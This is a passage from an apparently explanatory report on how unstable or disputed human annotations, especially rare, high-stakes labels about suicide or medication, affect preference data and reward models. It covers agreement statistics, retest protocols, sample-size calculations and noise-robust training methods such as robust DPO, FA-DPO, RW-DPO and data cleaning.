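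In the example, positive agreement is 100/200, or 50%, while negative agreement, the equivalent figure for unflagged responses, is 99.5%. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) uses positive agreement for rare types of harmful content in AI-generated images.

All these figures depend on how common harmful responses are. Suppose two annotators each flag 90% of the harmful responses and 1% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

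| Share of responses that are harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 89% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.80 | 82% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.42 | 43% |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row. Raw agreement rises as harmful responses become rarer, because most harmless responses are easy to leave unflagged. But when only 1% of responses are harmful, each annotator flags about 90 correctly and 99 by mistake out of every 10,000, and two annotators seldom make the same mistake.

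Vets have met this problem when deciding which dogs should not breed. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, compared two examiners' judgements of 60 dogs' left eyes. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was 0.18. Their agreement on the rare verdict, that an eye was too severely affected for breeding, was only 22%, because they both reached it for just one eye and disagreed on seven others. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data to make the two verdicts about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

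Kappa is low in the 10,000-response example because the annotators disagree about which responses to flag. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes a common objection that kappa underestimates agreement on rare categories because it is calculated as if annotators were always guessing. That does not explain the low kappa here, since positive agreement, which is calculated without any assumption about guessing, is almost the same (50%, compared with a kappa of 0.49). Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient that usually stays high when one label is rare, would be 0.99 and would hide the disagreement.

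A rare label can also be fairly reliable. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators checked social media posts for scams and adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both, but the average kappa across languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. According to the paper, kappa was low for scams partly because they are rare and partly because they are harder to recognise.

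### Life-and-death choices, repeated

Researchers can separate the effect of severity from that of ambiguity by holding the stakes constant and varying the difficulty. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

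Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one had waited six years longer, would be able to work more hours and was not obese. The other three involved real trade-offs, such as a longer life for one patient against more dependants for the other. The table shows results from the larger of two experiments, which had 52 participants. The last row is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

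| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that went to the more popular patient | Over 99% | 53% to 72% |
| A person's choices that matched their own most common choice | Over 99%, or 99.0% at lowest | 86% to 88% |
| Chance that two of a person's choices differ | 1% to 2% | Roughly 20% |

A patient's life could depend on each choice, but flips were more than ten times as common on the hard pairs. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because on all three hard pairs people took longer over the choices that departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They were also least consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. The 52 people may be steadier than typical annotators, because the researchers recruited 82 and excluded those who answered fewer than half of the questions.

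Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each patient now had eight characteristics, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own most common choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If everyone were equally inconsistent, the flip rate, which is how often two answers from the same person differ, would be about 11% to 32%. Again, people changed their answers least on the pairs with the fewest trade-offs.

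### Do the changed answers affect a model?

Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate small model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models trained on different sessions with the same person disagreed on 17.3% of pairs, on average. Much of this disagreement arose because 60 answers are too few to reveal even a fixed rule exactly. When the researchers generated the answers from such a rule, the models still disagreed on 10.7% of pairs. The remaining 6.6 points may reflect changes in people's judgements, although part of the gap could arise because human decisions are harder to model than the fixed rule.

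This is close to the March and April comparison because the same people supplied both sets of training data. But most of the pairs changed between sessions, and the models were far simpler than a reward model.

Keswani and colleagues compared how well models predicted the choices of people whose answers and decision rules were both relatively stable with how well they predicted the choices of people for whom both were unstable. A small neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together.

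A higher error rate does not prove that the models learned the wrong preferences, because inconsistent people also give noisier test answers. But in three of the four comparisons, the unstable group's errors became more frequent as more questions separated the training answers from the test answers. Constant random noise would not cause this rise, though changing priorities or growing fatigue could.

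The participants in both studies were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Their choices show that serious consequences do not make a person's answer stable, but they do not measure how often labels flip for AI responses about suicide or medication.

### Are severe cases clearer?

Most dangerous cases may be obvious. Almost any annotator would reject a response that helped a user plan an overdose, and would reject it again a month later. If most severe cases were like this, their labels would be more stable than average, and the fifth premise would apply to few of them. Afsharrad and colleagues found that safety accuracy was resistant to random label noise, which fits this view.

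In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity (a kappa of 0.09) and erasure (0.18). *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators' disagreements were mostly between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", with almost none between opposite ends of the scale. The lack of extreme mismatches suggests that people rarely call a response harmless when someone else considers it extremely harmful. The concentration of disagreements near the harmless end could be because most responses were near that end.

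Even so, many harmful labels can depend on disputed cases. A fifth person settled 143 disputes in *DisaBench* and judged 57 of the responses (40%) harmful. Among the responses on which the original annotators had agreed, 17.5% were labeled harmful. These figures imply that nearly half of all harmful labels depended on one person's decision.

Other results contradict the idea that severe cases are clear. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful AI responses were. Overall agreement was high (alpha of 0.80), but for one of the four models, disagreement exceeded 20% at the harmful end of the scale. Some of this disagreement would disappear with a two-way label, since "very harmful" and "extremely harmful" both count as harmful. In PluriHarms, large differences between two wordings were about as common for a dangerous request as for an ambiguous one.

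*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. Three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each response on eight aspects of safety and quality. The intraclass correlation was only 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means raters agree perfectly and values near 0 mean their ratings barely distinguish one response from another. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD.

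The correlations may be low partly because the responses were similar in quality, which would leave few differences for the psychiatrists to agree on. But this would not explain why some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical approaches. One put safety first, another emphasised keeping the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

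These interviews suggest that each psychiatrist might give the same ratings a second time, although nobody tested this. If so, the labels would change mainly when a different psychiatrist took over, and mostly in one direction. The study included only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common each approach is in the profession.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a similar subject. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-generated users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. All three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases, and alpha was 0.77. The published counts imply that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time.

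The form probably helped the clinicians agree because it had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians also trained together, received feedback after every 30 conversations and worked for the same company. Some matches were automatic, because clinicians who saw no risk in a conversation had to mark the other four aspects "not relevant". Krippendorff's warning about discussion implies that clinicians who had only the written form might agree less.

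OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether responses about suicide, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on AI were desirable. Annotators of its 2022 training data, who judged mostly ordinary requests, agreed at a similar rate of 72.6%. The comparison gives no sign that severe cases are clearer, though OpenAI's tests concentrated on challenging conversations, which would lower agreement.

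These results are easier to reconcile if a situation can be severe without the right response being clear. Two psychiatrists can agree that a user is in serious danger but disagree about whether the chatbot should insist on a crisis line or first keep the person talking. Clinicians may find it easier to agree on whether the chatbot mentioned a crisis line. Sometimes the danger itself is unclear. In a later statement, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

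| Example | Rare in the data | Severe | Ambiguous | Likely effect of relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request for help with an overdose | Yes | Yes | No | Few flips |
| Sedative user who cannot see a doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many flips, with possible harm |
| Choice between two poems in a little-used language | Yes | No | Yes | Many flips, with little harm |
| Long or short answer to an everyday question | No | No | Yes | Many flips, with little harm |

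### What one new annotator can change

Each annotator's threshold for harm matters a great deal when a dataset contains few harmful items. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 470 news extracts and Reddit posts about conditions such as depression and schizophrenia. Psychology professors and PhD students who specialised in stigma marked 87 of these texts as stigmatising in their final labels, even though the team had searched for likely examples after finding few in a random sample.

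In the second of four rounds, three annotators labelled 120 texts, and all three agreed on 62% of them. In the third round, with 150 texts, a new annotator replaced one of the three, and full agreement fell to 39%. The two who stayed agreed with each other on 68% of texts in the second round and 69% in the third. They flagged 30.0% and 24.7% of the third-round texts, while the new annotator flagged 66.7%.

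The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures for the third round.

| Pair of annotators | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two who stayed | 69% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 44% |
| New annotator and one who stayed | 54% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 52% |
| New annotator and the other who stayed | 55% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 51% |

The new annotator looks very different from the others on raw agreement and AC1, but kappa barely changes between pairs, and positive agreement is higher in pairs that include the new annotator. Someone who flags many texts will match more of another person's flags by chance, and positive agreement does not correct for this. An annotator who flagged every text would have a positive agreement of 46% with the colleague who flagged 30.0% of them. Teams therefore need to compare how often each annotator uses the rare label,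 as well as how often they agree.

The new annotator could also have changed the aggregate labels. The published figures imply that a majority vote would have flagged at least 55 of the 150 texts, while the two annotators who stayed flagged 45 and 37. Baes and colleagues avoided this by discussing every disagreement and revising their instructions. The new annotator was not necessarily wrong. The third round also used different texts and a new decision rule, so one person may not account for the whole change. Still, the steady agreement between the two who stayed suggests that the texts had not simply become harder.

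Replacing people with AI models would not remove the difficulty. Baes and colleagues tested four language models with five sets of instructions. Averaged across these combinations, the models' labels differed from the final label on 24% of the texts that the annotators had found easy and 51% of those they had found hard.

### From experts' labels to a model's decisions

An older medical experiment examined how this kind of difference affects trained models. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings from eleven consultants (senior doctors) in a Glasgow intensive-care unit. Each consultant had rated the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records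 from a different dataset.

The models often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.255 between pairs. One consultant gave the most severe rating to six of the 60 training patients, while another gave it to one. The models trained on their ratings gave it to 11.2% and 1.5% of the new records, or about 290 and 40 patients, so a difference of five labels in training became a difference of about 250 patients.

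The models agreed somewhat more about patients who died within the next hour (kappa 0.267) than about those who left intensive care alive (kappa 0.174). This fits the idea that extreme cases are clearer, but Sylolypavan and colleagues advise caution because the consultants had rarely used the most severe rating. No consultant rated the records twice. Some of the differences between models may also come from training on only 60 records, as in the kidney experiment. The result shows that differences between experts can carry over into a model's decisions, but these models were much simpler than today's language models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

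None of these teams traced a changed label to a harmful response. The kidney studies measured repeated judgements about serious decisions rather than AI responses, and the clinicians who judged AI responses about suicide did not judge them again weeks later. We therefore don't know how often labels on such responses flip, or whether the flips mostly favour caution or compliance.

The later steps are also unmeasured. The test described earlier, of reward models trained on two natural rounds of annotation, would cover only the first. Researchers would also need to train policies with those models and compare the policies' answers to the same high-stakes requests. If the April policy gave dangerous sedative schedules more often, the effect on users would still depend on how many people asked, whether other safeguards blocked the answer, and whether anyone followed it.

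## Measuring instability item by item and correcting for it

A team can find out how often its labels on medication or suicide flip by having people judge a sample of those pairs again. The result is useful only if the team chooses the sample carefully and reports each topic separately.

### A retest protocol

A workable retest has five steps:

1. Divide the dataset into strata, such as medication, self-harm and everyday questions, and draw a random sample of pairs from each.
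2. Wait about two weeks, so that annotators forget most of their first answers.
3. Have the same annotators judge the sampled pairs again under the same instructions. Hide their earlier answers, reshuffle the order of the responses and mix the repeated pairs with new ones.
4. Give the same pairs to fresh annotators from the same pool.
5. For each stratum, report the flip rate, the number of flips in each direction and a confidence interval for both.

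The two-week gap is modeled on the crowdworker retest described earlier. Mixing in new pairs helps keep the makeup of the batch from changing people's standards, as may have happened in the Estonian study. Comparing the original annotators' labels with those from fresh annotators shows how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

Retesting only the labels that software picks out as likely errors gives a biased estimate of the flip rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise against estimating error rates from such a selection for the same reason.

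Suppose a team retests 385 medication pairs and 96 labels flip, 60 of them away from the safer response and 36 towards it. The flip rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 29%. If annotators' odds of choosing the safer response in each pair had stayed the same, flips in each direction would be equally likely, even if most labels favoured the safer response. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 36 would then occur about 2% of the time. The share of labels favouring the safer response fell by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11.

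### What the sample costs

The number of pairs needed to estimate a flip rate f within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / m²

A team that does not know f can assume the worst case, 0.5. A margin of 5 points then requires 385 pairs. If medication makes up 1% of the dataset, a random sample of the whole dataset would need about 38,500 pairs to include 385 about medication. At two minutes per pair, annotating that sample would take nearly 1,300 hours, compared with 13 hours for 385 pairs drawn only from the medication stratum.

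The team must first find the medication pairs, usually with keywords or a classifier. The estimate then covers only the pairs that the search finds, and the search may miss those in which the user describes a drug without naming it. The stratum may also be too small for a precise estimate. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would have only 100 about medication, and retesting all of them once would give a margin of error of about 8 points if a quarter flipped.

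The formula fails when flips are very rare. If none of 60 retested pairs flips, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. Klie and colleagues recommend exact intervals, which would put the upper limit at about 6%. They also adjust for small batches, since checking most of a batch leaves little uncertainty about the rest. For a batch of 1,000, this lowers the required sample from 385 to about 278. The adjustment suits errors already present in the data, but it only partly applies to flips, because relabelling every pair still gives only one random draw for each.

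A team may only need to decide whether a stratum is stable enough to use. Klie and colleagues suggest doing this with acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that accepts or rejects a whole batch based on the number of faults in a sample. They found it can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate. For example, a team could retest 141 medication pairs and accept the stratum if no more than 28 flip. This rule would wrongly reject a stratum with a true flip rate of 15% about one time in twenty, and wrongly accept one with a rate of 25% about one time in ten.

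### More items or more annotators per item

To estimate a stratum's flip rate, a team should usually label more pairs rather than collect more labels per pair, because learning about one pair takes many labels. If annotators are evenly split on the sedative request, the team needs about 96 of them to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share who prefer the schedule. For all 385 medication pairs, that would take nearly 37,000 labels, almost as many as the untargeted retest.

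Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice in tests that compare AI models. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, they resampled real ratings to see how many a team would need to detect that one simulated model was worse than another. They made the worse model by randomly changing 30% of its responses. One dataset contained 350 conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. Detecting the difference there took 5,000 ratings using majority labels, at 40 per conversation, but 1,000 using the full spread of ratings, at 100 per conversation. On a dataset of toxic comments, a single rating per comment worked best for majority labels.

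In other studies, too, the best number of ratings per item depends on the task. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure for every dataset they tested, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible. But in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), where crowdworkers checked explanations of what single neurons in an AI model respond to, one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets. Most preference datasets have two-way labels and few annotators per item, and *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a test for AI judges, finds that tasks with either feature require more items.

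Annotators' personal habits further increase the number of ratings needed. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated all the comments in each batch of 20. When Pandita and colleagues kept those batches together in their resampling, the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500. A retest of 385 pairs by five people therefore contains less information than one by fifty, and its true margin of error is wider than 5 points.

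### Testing whether new labels change the model

A retest measures flips, but it does not show whether a reward model learns from them. To test that directly, as outlined earlier, researchers can train reward models on two independent rounds of annotation and compare their disagreements with those caused by random seeds alone, which control chance features of training such as the order of the data.

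Suppose the team trains five reward models on the March labels and five on the April labels, changing only the seed within each group. It then checks which response each model prefers in a separate set of medication pairs. If two models trained on the same labels disagree on 6% of pairs, and a March model and an April model disagree on 14%, the change of labels accounts for the other 8 points. There are 126 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, so if the labels made no difference, the March and April grouping would have less than a 1% chance of showing the largest gap.

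In the kidney experiment, Boerstler and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical answers with different random seeds, and the models in each pair disagreed on 2% to 10% of cases. Seeds alone could therefore explain part of the 17.3% disagreement between models trained on different sessions.

A gap between the March and April models could come from chance flips or from a shared change of standard. The team can separate these causes by shuffling the labels. For each pair, it tosses a coin to decide which of two new datasets gets the March label, and the other dataset gets the April label. The new datasets disagree on exactly the same pairs as the originals, but the shuffle spreads any shared change of standard evenly across both. If the March and April models differ more than models trained on the shuffled datasets do, the annotators' standards have probably changed. Repeating the shuffle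 several times would make the comparison more reliable.

The team could start by collecting new labels for 1,000 medication pairs, keeping all other labels unchanged, and retraining the model. This would miss any effect of label flips on other topics, but it would directly test whether relabelling one rare stratum changes the model's preferences within that stratum.

### Applying one correction to every label

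If retests find many flips, a team can change how it trains. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjusted the DPO loss for labels reversed at random. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary loss when the label says that response w beat response l, and let e be the label noise rate. Their loss is

((1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)) / (1 − 2e)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the reversed labels. Suppose e is 0.2 and the model correctly favours one response by a margin of 3. The ordinary loss is 0.05 for a correct label and 3.05 for a reversed one. The adjusted losses are −0.95 and 4.05. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average adjusted loss is 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, which is the ordinary loss for a correct label.

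The correction is right only on average, and it makes individual labels more influential. In the simplified setting that Chowdhury and colleagues analysed, their bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the noise rate. This factor is 1.7 at 20% noise and 5 at 40%.

The method also assumes that the team knows e and that e is the same for every pair. In practice, developers try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. A retest can guide the choice if the team first converts the flip rate into a noise rate.

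A uniform noise rate poorly describes a dataset with both clear and contested pairs. Suppose 95% of annotators choose the same response, but the team sets the noise rate e to 0.2. If 20% of labels were reversed, no response could receive more than 80% of them. The correction therefore implies a true share of 125%, and it keeps pushing the margin up without limit. On a contested pair with a 60% majority, it raises the implied share to 67%, treating some honest disagreement as error.

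### Estimating which labels to trust

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the noise rate vary between pairs. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates the chance that each pair's label is reversed from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is under the model, and the rewards the model gives them. Training alternates between this estimate and the policy. A pair with an estimated chance of 0.5 has no effect on the policy, and if the estimate is above 0.5, the method treats the label as reversed.

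With 40% of labels reversed, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO and 65.0% with plain DPO. But Xu and colleagues created the reversals artificially, using a model of the same general form as the one FA-DPO uses to detect them, although they made detection harder by letting FA-DPO's model use only length. Before reversing any labels, they also removed pairs whose responses had similar scores, nearly a third of the training data, so the experiment left out many of the pairs on which people are most likely to disagree.

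With no reversals added to UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, FA-DPO raised a smaller model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate hardly changed, at 66.9% compared with 67.0% for plain DPO. The estimate also depends on the two responses but not on which one the label favours, so it cannot represent annotators who often mistake harmful responses for harmless ones but rarely do the reverse.

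*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every pair its own weight instead of predicting errors from a few features. The method, RW-DPO, uses the label as given at a weight of 1, ignores it at 0.5, and reverses it at 0. It keeps the weight at 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs after reversing some labels at random. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred each policy's responses to those of a plain DPO policy trained on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

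| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, with the true noise rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO maintained its win rate as noise increased, but detecting reversed labels may not be the main reason. It lowered the weights of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unaltered ones. PLC-DPO, an earlier method that also adjusts pairs individually, performed just as well even though its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been reversed, so some of the benefit may come from correcting noise already in UltraFeedback or from making training less sensitive to any single label.

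Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can find. Suppose a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, and the method already knows the true reward margin d. With one label, its best guess about whether that label is reversed will still be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

where e is the mathematical constant, not the noise rate. At a margin of 3, the guess is wrong 5% of the time. On the sedative pair, where 60% of annotators favour one response, the margin is 0.41 and the guess is wrong 40% of the time. Better software cannot supply this missing information, but more labels on the same pair can.

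Errors concentrated in one kind of content are even harder to correct. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the reversed labels to a feature unrelated to the true preference and measured the angle between the learned and true preference directions. The angle was 0.153 with correct labels, 0.591 with plain DPO and 0.566 with RW-DPO, so RW-DPO removed little of the error. If most labels about medication are wrong in the same way, the policy may learn the mistake, and the method may then discount the few correct labels.

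*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* proposes another loss, designed so that even severe label noise does not change the trained model, and proves that no earlier alignment method had this property.

### Removing pairs or rewriting examples

Developers can also clean the data before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. One method used the votes of six public reward models and marked a pair as unreliable if most votes contradicted its label. Yeh and Li then removed the marked pairs or flipped their labels, trained Llama3-8B with DPO, and scored its responses with a different reward model. Higher scores are better, but scores are not comparable between datasets.

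| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels on those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only pairs that all six contradict | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs by majority vote improved the score on every dataset, while flipping their labels nearly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Yeh and Li found that many marked pairs had vague prompts or two poor responses, which flipping the label cannot fix. Some of the original labels were also right. It is less clear why removing only the unanimously rejected pairs lowered the score so much on PKU-SafeRLHF, but it means that even a conservative filter can make a model worse.

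No one knows the correct label for every pair, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many good labels each method removed. Reward models supplied both the votes and the final scores, and these models may share preferences that people do not have.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to improve the worked examples a model first learns from. They split the examples in half, train a model on each half and have each model write alternative answers for the other half. Annotators then compare the alternatives with the existing answers. In each round, the alternatives they prefer replace the existing answers in up to a set share of the examples (15% in most experiments), and a new model is trained on the revised set.

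Ye and colleagues used mistakes made by small language models and, in one experiment, by people working under time limits, rather than random flips. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. After two rounds, refinement had improved the model more than DPO had. They suggest that DPO fits unreliable comparisons too closely unless a strong penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and that this penalty then prevents the model from unlearning earlier mistakes.

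The comparisons still matter, since performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without asking for comparisons. If annotators consistently preferred dangerous sedative schedules, the refined examples would include those schedules. The study did not test a separate reward model with reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether refinement would beat the full RLHF process.

### What filtering can delete

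Filtering out contested pairs makes a dataset look more reliable because the remaining labels agree more, but it may remove the pairs that matter most. In the earlier 10,000-pair example, discarding every pair on which two annotators disagree would remove 48% of the contested pairs and fewer than 10% of the clear ones. If all 100 medication pairs were contested, about 48 would be removed, and the model would have less evidence about which dosing advice is acceptable.

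Filtering can also remove a minority's preferences from the data. If 30% of annotators consistently prefer more direct medical information, their labels will contradict both the majority and a reward model trained mainly on majority choices, so an automatic filter could treat those labels as mistakes. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that a majority vote also hides such disagreement.

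Teams can keep uncertain pairs by using soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each response. If that share is s for response A, the training loss is

−s × log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − s) × log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of s for A. For a 60% majority, the ideal margin is 0.41. If the share falls to 50% in April, the ideal margin falls to 0, whereas a single hard label could switch completely from A to B.

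A useful soft label must be specific to its pair. Conservative DPO softens every label by the same amount, and in the experiment by Luo and colleagues it did worse than plain DPO, winning 29.9% of comparisons when 30% of labels were reversed. Measuring the share of annotators who prefer a given response takes repeated labels for each pair. With five annotators and a true share of 60%, the measured share would typically be off by about 22 points. A team might therefore reserve larger panels for its high-stakes strata.

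Soft labels preserve disagreement in the data, but policy training can still remove it from the model's behaviour. With the settings from the earlier refusal example, a 60% majority for giving the sedative schedule would lead the ideal policy to give it about 98% of the time. If the choice could cause serious harm, clinicians and developers still need to agree on what the model should do and write that decision into the annotators' instructions.
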